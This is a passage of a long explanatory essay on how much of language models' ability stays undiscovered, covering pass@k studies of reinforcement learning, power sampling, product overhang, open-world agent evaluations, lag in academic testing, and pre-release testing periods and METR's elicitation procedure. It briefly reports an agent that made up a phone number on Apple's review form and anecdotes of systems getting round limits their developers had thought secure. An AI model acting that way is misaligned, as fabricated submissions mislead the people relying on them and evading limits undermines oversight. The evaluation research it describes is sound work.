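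The trained models were well ahead with one attempt, but the base models caught up and often overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's percentage scores as training continued, on a test set from Omni-MATH, a collection of hard competition problems.

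| Model | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled the model's score when it had one attempt at each problem, but reduced the share of problems it could solve at all. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once, and a trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning came from the base model and could not go beyond it. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, gave a different result. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved clearly more problems than its base model, however many attempts both had.

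The evidence that the base model overtook the trained models is more mixed than the evidence that it caught up. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three of the trained models finished slightly above the base model on the Omni-MATH test at 256 attempts, and all six did on MATH500, an easier set. They also reported that the base model assigns fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, which would suggest that it could have written them, but they checked this on only two problems.

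### When a success is only a guess

Success at very large *k* may not mean much, because a model given that many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶ chance, or about 23 per cent, of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. With 1,024 attempts, the number Yue and colleagues used for AIME, the chance would be about 64 per cent.

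Language models do not guess uniformly, so the real effect could be larger or smaller. A model might work out that the answer is a small even number and then try several, or it might make two mistakes that cancel out. These lucky answers help the base model more in this comparison because its answers vary more and so cover more possibilities.

Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading, by hand, the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. The base model had solved 25 such problems on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 24 of them had at least one sound solution. On AIME, they first removed problems that a model could sometimes answer without working, which left 18 of the 30. The base model had solved 7 of the hardest of these, and 5 had a sound solution, with one more unclear. The trained model had solved 6, and 4 had a sound solution.

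Guessing therefore can't explain the whole result, especially since the pattern also appeared in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a set of tests. But a few AIME problems are a small sample, and a claim based only on AIME scores at 1,024 attempts deserves little weight.

A model that produces a sound solution once in 1,000 attempts still shows a latent ability, although only someone with a good way to check its solutions could use it.

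### Better answers from the base model without training

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to match the trained model's single-attempt performance using only the base model. They assumed that the answers to which a base model assigns the highest probability are more likely to be right, and sampled those answers more often. Their method, power sampling, aims to produce answers in proportion to *p*⁴, where *p* is the base model's probability for the whole answer.

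Power sampling differs from the usual low-temperature setting, which makes a model favour the most probable next token at each step. Suppose opening A leads to one answer with probability 0.4, while opening B leads to two answers with probability 0.3 each, and both methods raise probabilities to the fourth power. Low-temperature sampling compares the openings, 0.4⁴ against 0.6⁴, and chooses B about 84 per cent of the time. Power sampling compares complete answers, 0.4⁴ against 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, and chooses A about 61 per cent of the time. It can therefore avoid an opening that is more probable but leads only to less probable answers.

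A computer cannot list every possible answer, so Karan and Du used an approximation. The model writes a block of text, goes back to a random point, and rewrites everything after it. The program then keeps either the old or the new version, favoring the one to which the base model assigns a higher probability. It repeats the rewrite and the choice ten times per block, and never checks whether the answer is correct. The method used almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

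These are some of their scores, in per cent. The last column is for models that they trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval (programming) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA (science) | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
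| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For the Qwen model on MATH500, power sampling recovered 87 per cent of the gain from training, and the ordinary low-temperature setting alone recovered 67 per cent. Neither method changed the weights, so this part of the performance was certainly latent. The large lead in the last row means less than it appears to, because reinforcement learning had barely improved Phi-3.5-mini at mathematics and had made it worse at programming.

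*Power-SMC* (2026) describes a later version of the method that is 7 to 40 times faster, and at least as accurate on 13 of 16 combinations of model and test.

### Problems that the base model never solved

Other researchers report that reinforcement learning can add abilities the base model lacks. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of tasks, with measures to stop its answers from becoming too uniform. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The training was much longer and more varied than the 450-step run in the table above, which may explain why the results differ.

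*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning tends to stop at the base model's limits because it needs some successes to start from. Reinforcement learning failed on the worst password-locked models for the same reason. The paper proposes a curriculum that lets the model build up to problems it could not have started with. It judges the result by whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model could not solve with the same large number of attempts.

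The test is sensible, but it cannot prove that the base model had no chance of success. A model that fails all 256 attempts could still have a true success rate of about 1 per cent. Those who say the late gain added a new ability therefore have to rule out bad luck, just as those who say it revealed an old one have to rule out lucky guesses.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves simple skills the model already has until it can combine them into solutions it did not produce before. This makes the dispute hard to settle, as a simple calculation shows. If the base model gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 95 per cent, it will solve the whole problem 36 per cent of the time.

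It is true both that the training only improved 20 existing skills and that the model can now solve a problem it practically never solved before. The second description is more useful for judging earlier tests. With 256 attempts, a tester would have had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of seeing the base model succeed, so missing the ability would not have been a failure of elicitation. The tester might still have noticed that the model could do the individual steps.

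### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

The most detailed recent comparison, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), gives some support to both sides. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent with one attempt per problem. With 256 attempts, the trained model solved 61.4 per cent of the problems and the base model 61.6 per cent, so the trained model's lead disappeared, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

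Power sampling did much worse in Zhang and colleagues' experiments than in Karan and Du's. On AIME, it gave no consistent improvement over taking the most probable token every time. On MATH500, across three models, it recovered only 18 to 27 per cent of the gain that training produced. Part of the difference comes from the baseline, because Zhang and colleagues compared power sampling with a base model that already used a fairly low temperature. The approximation also seems to work poorly on long answers, since the share of AIME responses ending in repetition rose from about 7 to 13 per cent. The result therefore shows a limit of this sampler, and a better one might still reveal more ability in the base model.

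Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the answer but substituted the trained model's token whenever the two models disagreed about the most probable one. Replacing only about 4 per cent of tokens recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain. A single word can change everything that follows, so this does not necessarily mean the base model already had 96 per cent of the ability. With the replacements, the average response grew from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens. The trained model also acted as a tool by supplying the important choices, so by the French dictionary test this is weak evidence of a latent ability.

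In another experiment, they made the base model begin its answers with "Alright", as the trained model always did, without using the trained model during generation. The base model's score rose from 10.0 to 13.2 per cent, about a third of the gain from training, and a one-word prompt can't have supplied any mathematics. The exact figure is uncertain, since starting with "Alright, I" raised the score only to 11.6. The trained model also often writes "Wait" when it checks its work, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed points lowered the score to 4.5. The trained model had apparently learned when a pause was useful, which a simple rule could not reproduce.

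The combination of the two models solved 67.5 per cent of the problems at 256 attempts, significantly more than the trained model alone. The combination's lead over the base model could be due to chance. The result shows that a trained model's own score at large *k* can understate what the training contributed. Zhang and colleagues say it does not show that training created new lines of reasoning, because a mixture of two models differs from both.

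For short training runs on mathematics in small open models, the evidence favours Yue and colleagues' view that most of the gain comes from more reliably solving problems the base model could sometimes solve. Longer or better-organised training can probably add abilities in the practical sense, but nobody has shown how much of the progress in frontier models comes from this. For example, METR measured a large gain on agent tasks from OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4, but did not test whether the base model would have completed the same tasks with hundreds of attempts. Outsiders can seldom run that test on the best closed models because it requires access to the base model.

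## Who explores released models, and whether exploration keeps pace

Once a model is public, its developer does only a small part of the exploring. Users, companies, academics and governments do the rest, and each group tends to notice different things.

### From a first sighting to accepted knowledge

A finding usually starts as an anecdote. Other people try the capability on their own problems, somebody measures how often it works, and eventually everyone takes it for granted. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's chess ability surprised people, and within a month it had an estimated rating. Progress on author identification has been much slower, and there is still no reliable estimate of how often it works. Some claims fail the first check, such as the claim that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems.

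People may collect reports of a model's behaviour before anyone measures it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts anecdotes of surprising AI behaviour into five overlapping groups. Some describe systems that got round limits their developers had thought secure, and others describe odd proposals that scientists could test. Such a collection helps researchers notice when different people have seen the same behaviour, but it can't show how common that behaviour is.

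Ordinary users try the widest range of tasks, and the specialists among them can recognise a good answer that a professional tester would miss. Sean Heelan could tell that o3 had found a real Linux flaw because finding such flaws was his job. But users seldom record their failures. Academics add counts and run control experiments, such as the rows of dots that ruled out one explanation of chain-of-thought prompting. Independent evaluators like METR build tasks and scaffolds that few academics have time for, and a government institute like AISI can pay for very large token budgets.

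Developers can study their own usage data, which nobody else has. They can spot a new kind of request among millions of others and investigate it with the base model and unreleased tools. The logs record requests and answers, but they often don't show whether an answer was right. They also can't reveal an ability that no user has tried to use.

### Product overhang

People who build products have a strong reason to look for unused abilities. One of them, Boris Cherny, created Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets a model work on software by running commands on the user's computer. He joined the company in September 2024 and began by writing a small program to learn how its API worked. In a podcast interview transcribed by Versolexis, he describes giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a tool for running commands, adapted from an example in Anthropic's documentation, and asking it what music he was listening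 to. The model wrote a short program in AppleScript, a language for controlling Mac applications, and looked up the song in his music player. Cherny didn't know AppleScript and hadn't thought the model could do this.

Cherny calls the general situation "product overhang", which he defines in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* as a model being able to do something that no existing product lets it do. This is the missing-complement problem from a business point of view. He built the first version of Claude Code in a couple of days, and a fifth of Anthropic's engineers used it on the day of its internal release. In 2026 he said he still had the same feeling about current models.

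Cherny's own story only partly fits the term. When Claude Code launched publicly in February 2025, it wrote about 10 per cent of his code, because the model was not very good at programming. Early users mostly had it run routine commands, manage servers and write simple tests. Claude Code now writes all of his code, but much of that improvement came from newer models, and Cherny says Anthropic builds for the model it expects to have in six months. So Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a latent ability to operate a computer through typed commands, but there is no good evidence that it could already do most of a programmer's coding.

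Users often discover uses that developers then build into products. Programmers started keeping text files of instructions for the model to read, and Anthropic made this a standard feature. Later, data scientists and people in finance and sales began using Claude Code, a tool for programmers, for their own work. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, the team noticed and built Cowork, a version for people who don't program, in about ten days. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic prefers to give new capabilities to technical users first and to everyone else afterwards. The wider public may therefore first encounter a capability well after programmers have become used to it.

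Experience with an older model can make people worse at finding what a new one can do. Cherny was tracing a memory leak (a fault that makes a program use more and more memory) by hand when a colleague asked Claude Code to find it. The model wrote a small tool to analyse the data and found the leak before he did. Cherny says he has to keep relearning this lesson because part of his mind is stuck six months in the past.

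Cherny heads the product and gains if customers believe that models can do much more than today's software allows. Platformer's interviewer also discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Cherny's account of particular events is detailed and plausible, but his claim that a large overhang remains is an impression that he doesn't support with any measurement.

### Long tasks in the real world

A benchmark can miss an ability because an unrelated obstacle stops the agent. An agent that could have finished a task may get stuck on a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors, or run out of its token allowance. A person could clear the obstacle in a minute, but nobody can do that for hundreds of tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) recommends running a few long, realistic tasks in addition to benchmarks,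 and letting people help the agent past such obstacles. Researchers then read the record of what the agent did instead of relying on a single score.

They identify five typical features of these evaluations: a real setting, a task that would take a person days or weeks, a small number of tasks, permission for humans to step in, and close reading of the logs. An evaluation doesn't need all five. For example, they count a project in which Anthropic's models built a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, even though the work took place in a closed environment. That project cost about $20,000, which is too much for researchers to repeat such tests hundreds of times.

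For their own first test, they asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Besides writing the code, the agent had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get through the company's review. It succeeded, and needed avoidable help only once, when it lost track of where it had stored some login details. The test cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on development. Nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had finished its review. They also found in the logs that the agent had changed its own method to use fewer tokens and had made up a phone number for the review form. A pass-or-fail score would not have included either detail.

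One success is enough to show that an agent can publish a simple app under these conditions, which is useful for app store operators who may soon face thousands of automated submissions. But one run can't establish a success rate or which of two models is better, because the same agent might do quite differently on a second run. Human help also makes it harder to tell how much of the work the agent did. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge all of this and add that a repeat a year later would not be the same test, because the agent could find different information online.

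Failures are harder to interpret. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents worked on the questions behind two AI papers, and the papers' authors judged the results. The agents had no trouble running real experiments that used hundreds of hours of computing time, and they proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own early ideas. They produced a few minor findings that interested the authors but did not substantively answer either question. About a dozen people had predicted the outcome in a survey, and their median estimate gave this more modest level of success a 60 per cent chance.

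The agents' main fault was settling on unpromising approaches too quickly. The researchers tried to make them explore for 48 hours before writing a paper, but a second agent could waive the rule if it judged that they had explored enough. A stricter rule might have produced better work. Given this set-up and a sample of two projects, the failure is decent evidence of what such agents did in mid-2026, but only weak evidence of the best they could have done.

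### Models that explore other models

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) has models do the exploring, because people can run only so many tests. One model, the scientist, invents tasks for another, the subject, which can be a copy of the same model. In each round, the scientist sees a random sample of earlier tasks and writes a new family of tasks as computer code, with instructions and a scoring method. It compares the new family with the most similar tasks already collected and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. The subject attempts each task that is kept several times, writing out its reasoning. The method counts consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

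With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks, at about 10 cents each. They ranged from code and number puzzles to legal texts. One success was a new 17-clue version of Einstein's riddle, a logic puzzle, which the researchers could not find online. In a survey, people judged 92.2 per cent of the tasks clear and valid. Their marking agreed fairly well with the automatic marking, with an F1 score of 0.86 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a judge misses correct answers or accepts wrong ones). The automatic judge accepted slightly too many wrong answers, and agreement was lower on the tasks people rated very difficult, where a surprising ability would matter most.

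One of the paper's own examples shows how difficult the marking is. GPT-4o had to describe a solid object from its front, side and top views, and the paper presents its answer as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. The side view shows a rectangle with a triangle on top, 5 units tall in total, so the object should have a box under its pointed roof. GPT-4o described a square pyramid 3 units high, then gave its total height as 5. The views are also inconsistent, because the front view has a 4-unit square below a 3-unit triangle, which would make the object 7 units tall instead of 5.

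In the second example, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each one, and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place, which the paper treats as a failure to follow simple instructions. But a case-sensitive program would have done the same, because the second step had already changed "dog" to "Dog". Two examples aren't enough to overturn a survey, but somebody should read any surprising result from this method before believing it.

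After 5,000 rounds, about 20 per cent of the scientist's proposals were still new, so the search was far from finished. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as the scientist instead, produced 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o, more than twice as many as the previous scientist. Some were much stranger, such as designing a language for an underwater species that navigates by echoes. The size of the collection therefore depends heavily on which model proposes the tasks, and is not a reliable count of GPT-4o's abilities.

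The method greatly increases the variety of tasks but hardly varies how the subject attempts them. GPT-4o always received a single text prompt and reasoned step by step, so the experiments would have missed any capability that needed a tool, a long working session or an unfamiliar kind of prompt. The method would also have difficulty detecting that a model can identify authors, because the scientist would need a correctly attributed passage that was not in the subject's training data.

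Some later systems use the results so far to choose what to test next. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025), a model breaks a field into a hierarchy of capabilities, and a program uses earlier scores to choose among them. This needs fewer tests, but the experiments used a fixed list of capabilities, so they could not find one outside the list. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (Xu, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) looked for weaknesses instead. Its program mostly tests the topics that have looked hardest so far and sometimes tries a random one. It found the hardest topics for translation and factual questions after exploring only 6 per cent of the possibilities. An elicitation team might use a list of these hard topics to decide where to look for a better method, although some of the topics will be hard because the model doesn't know the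 answers.

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) describes a system that changes both the models and the tasks. It reports that the resulting group of models has a broader range of capabilities than models from methods that aim directly at benchmark scores. Because the models change, a new ability may never have existed in the original, so the method is closer to further training than to finding out what an existing model can do.

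### What the academic papers test

Most academic papers that test language models use models already behind the best available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) started with 112,303 records published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 18,574 papers that tested a named language model on a practical task, in fields like medicine, law and education. They placed each paper's best model on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and compared it with the best model publicly available when the researchers ran their tests. The median gap was 10.45 points, which is larger than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5.

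The figure of 10.45 depends on a guess about dates. Of the 4,757 papers with usable full text, only 18.4 per cent gave the date of testing. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that it took place 180 days before publication, or when the model came out if that was later. If the researchers had actually tested earlier, the best model of the day would have been weaker and the real distance smaller. The assumption makes a large difference:

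| How the audit dated the tests | Median distance from the best model (points) |
|---|---|
| On the day of publication, unless stated | 14.84 |
| 180 days before publication, unless stated | 10.45 |
| 365 days before publication, unless stated | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index | 3.52 |

The last two figures are close, which might mean that researchers usually test about a year before they publish. But researchers who state when they tested may also choose models more carefully, and medical papers state this much more often than coding papers do. There is good evidence that a lag exists, but its usual size could be anywhere from 3 or 4 points to more than 10.

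The lag is also growing under every assumption about dates, by about 4 points a year in the main analysis. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a separate study of 11,628 medical records, which found that the delay between a model's release and the papers that mention it is getting longer. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was still the most commonly tested model in the first quarter of 2026.

Few papers report enough detail for a reader to judge how hard the researchers tried. Among full papers that tested a model capable of extended reasoning, 21.2 per cent reported whether the reasoning was switched on. Among those that tested a model capable of using tools, 5.6 per cent reported whether it had access to tools. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.18 per cent) reported all the settings that applied. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A doctor who reads that AI fails at some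 kind of diagnosis may be unable to find out that the researchers used a small, two-year-old model without tools.

To illustrate how such choices could add up, Gringras and Salahshoor apply nine downgrades to a score of 80.8 per cent on a software test, lowering it to 9.9 per cent. This drop is not a measured elicitation gap, because six of the nine steps are estimates from other comparisons and the three measured ones also involve switching to an older model. The audit found no clear sign that papers with negative conclusions tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, so it offers little support for the suspicion that critics choose weak models on purpose.

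The audit measures how far the literature lags behind the best available model, not how much ability remains undiscovered. It would record no lag if researchers tested the newest model so badly that they missed most of what it could do, and a large lag if they spent a year getting remarkable results from GPT-4. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they don't know which conclusions would change with a newer model or better settings. They also estimate that their search missed roughly 40 per cent of relevant papers from 2023 onwards.

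### Is the gap growing?

One reason to expect the gap to grow is that new models arrive faster than people can study them. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside users in June 2020 and released GPT-4 in March 2023, 33 months later. It released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with versions 5.1 to 5.6 in between, or about one new version every two months. This comparison exaggerates the change, because the newer version numbers mark smaller steps and OpenAI also released several models between GPT-3 and GPT-4. But someone who needed 23 months to measure an effect, as with GPT-3's worked examples, would now be measuring it on a model that most people had stopped using.

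Shorter intervals lead to less study of each model only if the amount of study grows more slowly than the number of models. If there are five times as many models and ten times as much effort, each model gets twice as much effort on average. Academic effort seems to have grown very fast. Gringras and Salahshoor counted 8,775 papers from 2025, more than from the three previous years together. Academics also still study old models, and GPT-4 or GPT-4o was the main model in 2,347 of the 2025 papers. But most of those papers probably applied familiar methods to a new subject, and few report using tools or scaffolds.

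The people most likely to invent a new method have less reason to stay with an old model. Cherny estimates that a good scaffold might raise performance by 10 to 20 per cent, and that the next model then roughly wipes out the gain. A company that believes this will often do better to wait than to keep improving what it has. Techniques invented for one model can still be useful, because people can try them on the next one as soon as it appears, as Kelsey Piper did with her authorship test. People therefore have many more known methods to try on a new model than they had for GPT-3, and the capabilities that remain hidden are more likely to need a method or a question that nobody has thought of.

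AI safety researchers disagreed in 2025 about the size of this gap. Those who thought it was large and often underestimated pointed out that people in 2020 didn't know most of what GPT-3 could do, and that companies put far more work into the next model than into understanding the last one. They also argued that a sceptic's failure to name a hidden ability proves little, because nobody could have named the GPT-3 discoveries in advance. That is a fair reply to someone who claims the gap is zero, but it doesn't show that the gap is growing, since people could have made the same argument about any model at any time.

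Others think the gap has stayed level or narrowed since GPT-4. Developers now use large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which produces much of the improvement that users once got from clever prompts. Once a model has learned to reason, use tools and correct itself, users have fewer easy gains left to find, at least on the kinds of task it trained on and at similar token budgets. METR's GPT-4 experiment fits this view, because OpenAI's training improved performance far more than METR's best scaffold did. GPT-5.6 Sol's result on ARC-AGI-3 suggests this view has limits, because changing two settings nearly tripled the heavily trained model's score on the public games.

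The same people accept that models may have unused ability on messy tasks, where success is hard to check and developers can't train models as easily. As a rough upper limit, they suggest assuming that a model could, with better elicitation, do as well on messy tasks as it does on the tasks it trained on. This is a sensible precaution for a job like running a shop, which uses many of the same skills as office or programming work. It helps much less with an ability like naming an author, because there may be no trained task to compare it with.

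When models do badly at a messy task, it is also hard to tell whether they are bad at that kind of task or nobody has tried hard enough to make them work. Kapoor and colleagues report that agents can handle text-based tasks 10 to 100 times longer than the tasks they can do by looking at a screen and clicking. Anthropic has put much more work into Claude Code than into its experiments with an AI shopkeeper, so some of the shopkeeper's mistakes might disappear with equal effort. But models may be worse at this kind of work, in which case better scaffolding would not help much.

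Token budgets give the clearest sign that the amount of undiscovered ability is growing. On AISI's hacking tasks, models from before November 2025 gained less from very large budgets than later ones did. A tester who kept the budget fixed would miss more of a new model's ability than of an old one's. One participant in the 2025 debate guessed that spending far more on computation could make a model perform like one released 6 to 12 months later, though the price would make this impractical for most uses. If that lead stays the same in months while models improve faster, the amount of undiscovered ability still grows.

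Retesting old models could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers would keep a set of private tasks and test each model at release and every six months afterward, using the best methods known at the time and the same spending limit. If models from 2025 gained more in their first two years than models from 2023 did, the gap would be growing. Researchers could also check whether the best model of 18 months ago, with today's methods, matches today's models.

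The existing retests covered GPT-3 with worked examples, GPT-4 with METR's scaffolds, and GPT-5.6 Sol with two changed settings. They used different tasks with different room for improvement, so their results can't establish a trend. I think the gap has probably narrowed since GPT-4 for ordinary programming and mathematics tasks. It has probably widened for very long or expensive tasks, and there is no evidence either way for abilities that nobody trains or tests. Better evidence will have to come from open-weight models or from old models that developers agree to keep available, because a closed model may be withdrawn before its second retest.

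## What testing before release can and cannot establish

Developers must rely on what they and a few outside evaluators can find in the weeks before launch when deciding whether to release a model, because they can't wait for years of retesting.

### How long outside testers have had

miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing periods given in system cards and evaluators' reports. An AI model did most of the research and its compiler only spot-checked it, so individual figures may be wrong. These are some of the entries.

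| Model | Release | Tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's outside experts | About 2.5 months (inferred from dates) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
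| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. None of the later tests in the table lasted that long. METR received GPT-5 20 business days before its release but spent three weeks testing it. AISI had three days with Claude Opus 4.6, 15 per cent of the recommended time. These cases may not be typical, because many developers don't disclose how long outside testers had.

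Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken significant time to develop. Even three weeks is short compared with some of the discovery lags described earlier. Thirty-six days after o3's release, and long after METR's test had ended, Sean Heelan reported the Linux flaw that the model had found.

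Some of these evaluators also tested a different version from the one released. METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, AISI an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. If the developer trains the model further after the test, a finding that the model lacks some skill may no longer be true at launch. METR (2026) had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol, with both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR did not say how long it had them.

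As conditions of access, METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information, so METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### METR's procedure for eliciting capabilities

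In 2024 METR published guidelines for estimating what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without doing all of that work. Testers need a development set of tasks, which they can study and adjust the model to, and a test set, which they hold back until the end.

Testers begin with basic elicitation, which means fine-tuning the model to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent. They also give it the best scaffold available, which must at least let the model reason in writing, run commands, see the results and manage tasks too long for its input limit. If there are several versions of the model or the scaffold, the testers use the one that performs best. A new model that is noticeably worse than older ones at simple tasks, such as following a required format, needs more work before the test.

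The testers then run the model on the development set, read the failures and sort them into three types.

| Failure | Example | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fix it | Fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it | Leave it as a failure |
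| Trade-off | The model checks every step and runs out of tokens | Fix it in a way that should work on other tasks, or decide to correct it by hand | Correct it by hand if that was the decision, and otherwise leave it |

A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. An attentive person without specialist knowledge could usually spot and correct it, and it keeps happening in the same direction. For example, if a model always underestimates how hard tasks are, the failure is probably spurious. If it sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates the difficulty, the failure is more likely to be real.

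The testers repeat this work until they have dealt with all spurious failures and every other major type of failure. If new causes keep appearing, they may instead stop after dealing with the five biggest. Then they run the test set to check whether the improvements carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

Suppose a model completes 22 of 100 test tasks, and the testers judge 9 of its failures spurious, 12 trade-offs and 57 real. Its score is 31 per cent if they count the spurious failures as successes, and 43 per cent if they count the trade-offs too. How testers classify failures can therefore nearly double the score. A developer who wants a low score has a reason to classify failures as real, so METR suggests that a third party could check the records.

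The testers also look for signs that the score is wrong. If a model scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs of one task, the task may be ambiguous or the software may be crashing. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, and a much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests the improvements fit only the development tasks. METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on a reference model such as GPT-4. Testers can also try it on a password-locked model to see whether they recover an ability they know it has.

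In the final report, the testers explain every test run that did not get full marks. They state that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is sufficient. They don't have to prove that no such way exists, because METR accepts that a team trying 100 strategies might find a large gain within a week. Ideally, another team later tries to beat the score.

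METR called these recommendations "reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed that the three types of failure behave as it expected. METR wrote in its *Resources* that it hoped a small, experienced team could do the work within a month. A month is longer than METR, AISI or SecureBio spent on any model in the table of testing periods.

### What evaluators do now

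METR now gets some of its evidence from the developer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the model's raw reasoning, answers to a risk questionnaire, and a guide to setting up its Codex harness. The guide should make outsiders less likely to use a scaffold poorly suited to the model, as happened with Sol on ARC-AGI-3.

METR also studies models that companies use internally. A January 2025 post in METR's *Updates* argues that testing before release is not an adequate framework, because a model can be dangerous before the public gets it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR began a second round in August, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Assessments like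 these can find a capability well before launch, or in a model that the company never releases.

Developers run their own tests as well. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes three common approaches. A relative assessment compares a new model with one the developer has already judged safe enough. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model has a particular skill that experts think an attacker would lack. In a threat simulation, people attempt a large part of a simulated attack with and without the model, so researchers can measure how much it helps. Relative assessments can use quick automated benchmarks, while studies with human participants take much longer.

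Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with Claude Fable 5 and finds it no more capable overall. This is useful, but any mistake in assessing Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5. If testers missed an ability in the older model, they could easily miss it in the newer one too. Comparing benchmark scores can also miss a new kind of skill, such as operating a computer. The Frontier Model Forum therefore advises developers to consider testing such skills separately, even if the model scores lower than its predecessors on ordinary benchmarks.

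### How large should the safety margin be?

Testers can add a safety margin to a result to allow for methods they didn't try. Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if it could complete 45 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks, and the testers measure 30 per cent. METR (2024) provides two possible allowances, both from its GPT-4 experiment:

| Source of the allowance | Allowance (points) | Adjusted score | Result |
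|---|---|---|---|
| METR's improvements to the scaffold | 8 | 38% | Passes |
| OpenAI's post-training | 26 | 56% | Fails |

(The second allowance is the 25-point gain described earlier, which METR gives as 26, presumably because of rounding.)

The measured score is the same in both rows, so the result depends on the allowance. The model passes with any allowance below 15 points. The right allowance depends on what could still happen to the model. The smaller one might suit a finished model behind an API, whose users can change the prompt and scaffold but not the weights. The larger one would better suit an early checkpoint that the developer will train much further.

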